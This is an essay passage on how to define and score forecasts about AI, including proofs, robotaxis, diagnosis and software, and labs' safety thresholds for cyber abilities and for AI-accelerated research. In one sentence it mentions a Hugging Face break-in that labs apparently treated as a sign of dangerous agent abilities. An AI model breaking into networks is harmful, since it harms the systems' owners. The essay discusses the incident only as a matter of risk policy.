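A better way to choose is to look at the task. One success is enough if people can check the result and keep it.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. People announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. But Alpöge's is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

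Volunteers certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

- Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
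- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

These criteria came from a blog post of 12 November, eight days before the release, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit the result. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately ran all 175,187 files through Lean's core checker and published the scripts so others could repeat the check.

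Claude's success rate doesn't matter here, because the theorem would be just as true if Claude had failed 10,000 times first, and nobody needs Claude to prove it again. Anthropic's choice of when to announce the result matters only to someone who had bet on the date. The same applies to a faster algorithm or a counterexample to a conjecture.

The proof settles only some forecasts about mathematics. It doesn't show how often AI can prove a theorem on request. Alpöge worked with Claude, so people could dispute whether a forecast that AI would prove the hypothesis unaided had come true. A forecast that mathematicians would understand the proof by the end of November would have failed or nearly failed. On 22 November, Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, still took the proof's main inequality from the Lean code instead of proving it in ordinary mathematical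 language.

A taxi service is different because nobody can reuse a successful ride. At Waymo's 500,000 paid rides a week, a success rate of 99.99% would still mean 50 failures. The forecaster has to specify both a success rate and a limit on how bad the failures can be, and one perfect trip provides almost no evidence about either.

A program, like a proof and unlike a taxi ride, can be kept once it is made, but tests don't catch every fault. METR found that maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests. The weight to give one success therefore depends on how well the result can be checked. A single finished rewrite of an old program is strong evidence, because engineers can check it against the original. When an agent builds something new from a vague request, only the customer can judge whether it is right.

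### Dangerous abilities

A company that wants to use an agent for security testing needs one that works most of the time, but an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success. An agent that breaks into one network in 100 would fail any reasonable reliability threshold, yet it would already be dangerous. The AI companies seem to have treated the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of danger in this sense. A source told Axios that this single incident had started a broader change in how the labs thought about building larger models safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

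Policymakers can reasonably act before even a laboratory demonstration. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* should the danger turn out to be real, it is worth taking when the probability of danger is above *C*/*L*. If the loss would be 20 times the cost, that threshold is 5%, far below what anyone would accept as proof.

OpenAI acted on something like this principle in August 2026, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity abilities (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the "critical" level and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). If OpenAI had waited for proof before slowing down, it would have lost those weeks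 of preparation.

Anthropic's safety policy has special provisions for the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two did before. AI, not just extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the provisions apply if the company comes to "observe or expect" the doubling. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met this condition because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In a report dated the day before, it did not consider its newest released model to have met the condition.

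Anthropic calls this condition a threshold. In a forecaster's terms, the doubling is the milestone, and "observe or expect" sets a low threshold for it. A low threshold suits a warning because benchmark scores show that progress has sped up only after the research that produced the new models is over.

Measurement could hardly have settled the matter anyway, because the estimated speed-up was only 1.5% below the line of a factor of two. In August Anthropic had reported a speed-up of less than two, and METR calculated 1.97 using figures from the unredacted report. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that the company's models had already crossed the line by 15 July, though Zinner adds that most researchers involved at both organizations lean towards thinking they had not.

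A serious drawback of using expectation as a threshold is that outsiders can't check it. METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't name those models or give the expected speed-up. If the question is whether Anthropic would declare the condition met in 2026, the answer is clearly yes, but the declaration alone doesn't show whether AI had doubled the pace of progress by then.

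Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs agree on limits for an even earlier signal, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Labs would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that models learn much of their skill at coding and solving problems in a later stage, reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could end up with very different abilities.

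### Medical diagnosis

"AI can diagnose disease" is hard to classify because some diagnoses are like proofs and others are like taxi rides.

Suppose specialists can't explain a patient's symptoms, an AI system suggests a rare genetic disease, and a laboratory test confirms it. One success is enough for that patient. The doctors can check the diagnosis and continue to rely on it, and ruling out nine earlier wrong suggestions would have required little more than nine tests. One documented example is therefore enough to fulfill a forecast that AI will solve a case specialists couldn't.

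Screening differs because the same laboratory test can check everyone the system flags, but nobody tests the people it clears. Suppose a system screens 100,000 people, 500 of whom have the disease, and it detects 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. It flags 5,425 people, and follow-up tests identify the 450 who are ill. The 50 it missed are among the 94,575 people it cleared, and doctors could find them immediately only by testing everyone in that group.

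A developer can therefore collect hundreds of confirmed successes from such a system without learning how many patients it misses. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% would require testing it on about 300 sick people without a single miss. If one person in 200 is sick, researchers would have to fully examine about 60,000 people to find that many. Sepsis is easier to study because patients who have it soon become visibly ill, so the Michigan researchers could count the cases the hospital program had missed.

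The division between checkable results and repeated services still holds in diagnosis, but a forecaster has to apply it to a particular use. Suggesting an answer in a puzzling case and clearing thousands of healthy people are different milestones, and a system could reach the first one years earlier.

### Rewriting "AI can write software by 2027"

Someone who makes this forecast in December 2026 could mean the start or the end of 2027, and anything from one impressive program to a change in how companies work. The table splits the forecast into five statements. The dates and limits are placeholders, and a forecaster would also give each statement a probability.

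| By | What AI does | Success rate | Human assistance | Cost | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | Builds programs from ten strangers' written requests | At least 1 of the 10, with every attempt public | None after the request | Under $500 per attempt | The customers, whom an outside organization has picked |
| 30 June 2027 | Completes the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 | A score of 70%, with one attempt per task | None | Under $50 per task | Cognition, which holds the secret tasks |
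| 31 December 2027 | Resolves ordinary issues in 20 open-source projects | Maintainers accept first drafts nearly as often as human changes | No comments before the verdict | Less than a freelancer's fee | Maintainers who don't know who wrote each change |
| 31 December 2028 | Writes 90% of merged changes for a year at ten companies outside the AI industry | No more reversals than before the companies used AI | People specify the work and read at most one change in ten | Lower total cost per change than before | An auditor with access to company records |
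| 31 December 2029 | Runs and repairs a program with 10,000 daily users for a year | Working 99.9% of the time, with no loss of users' data | None, apart from users' bug reports | Less than one programmer's salary | An outside auditor |

AI may already be able to do what the first statement requires, but the statement is still useful because it obliges the developer to publish the failures. Giving each statement its own date follows Brooks's approach to home robots.

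"Nearly as often" in the third statement needs a numerical margin. Maintainers in METR's study accepted 68% of the human changes. If the true acceptance rate for AI changes is the same, a test needs about 270 human changes and 270 AI changes to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of more than ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Ruling out a gap of more than five points takes about 1,080 of each. METR's study had only 47 human changes, so even the ten-point margin would need a larger trial.

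The FrontierCode statement may become outdated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, and OpenAI has already abandoned two coding benchmarks. The resolution criteria should therefore specify what happens if Cognition changes or withdraws the test. They should also name a second judge, because Cognition sells its own coding agent.

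### Scoring an old forecast

Nobody can add resolution criteria to a forecast after its date has passed. A judge can keep to the forecaster's words, use the context to discard readings that the forecaster can't have meant, and report every verdict that remains. "AI will drive cars by 2020" has at least these:

| Reading | Before 1 January 2020 | By 31 December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A car drives through ordinary traffic with no one able to take the wheel | Met in 2015 | Met |
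| The public can hail a driverless taxi somewhere | Not met | Met, in Phoenix |
| People can buy a car that needs no supervision | Not met | Not met |
| A car can drive wherever a person could | Not met | Not met |

The verdict on taxis depends entirely on whether "by 2020" includes the year 2020. The wording alone is ambiguous, so the judge should report both answers.

Context can rule out some thresholds entirely. If a carmaker's chief executive had made the forecast to customers, they would have expected a car they could buy. Chris Urmson's hope that his son would not need a licence by 2020 can't refer to a single test drive, or to taxis in one suburb of Phoenix unless the family lived there. His hope didn't come true on any reading that fits what he said.

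A judge comparing many forecasters may need a single score for each. Suppose someone gave the 2020 forecast an 80% chance, and the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that the forecaster meant something that came true. The Brier score is 0.04 if the forecast counts as met and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the weighted score is 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.46. The judge should also publish the two separate scores, because other people may disagree with the 30%. It helps to write down the readings and their weights before looking up what happened, and to apply them to every forecaster who used the same words.
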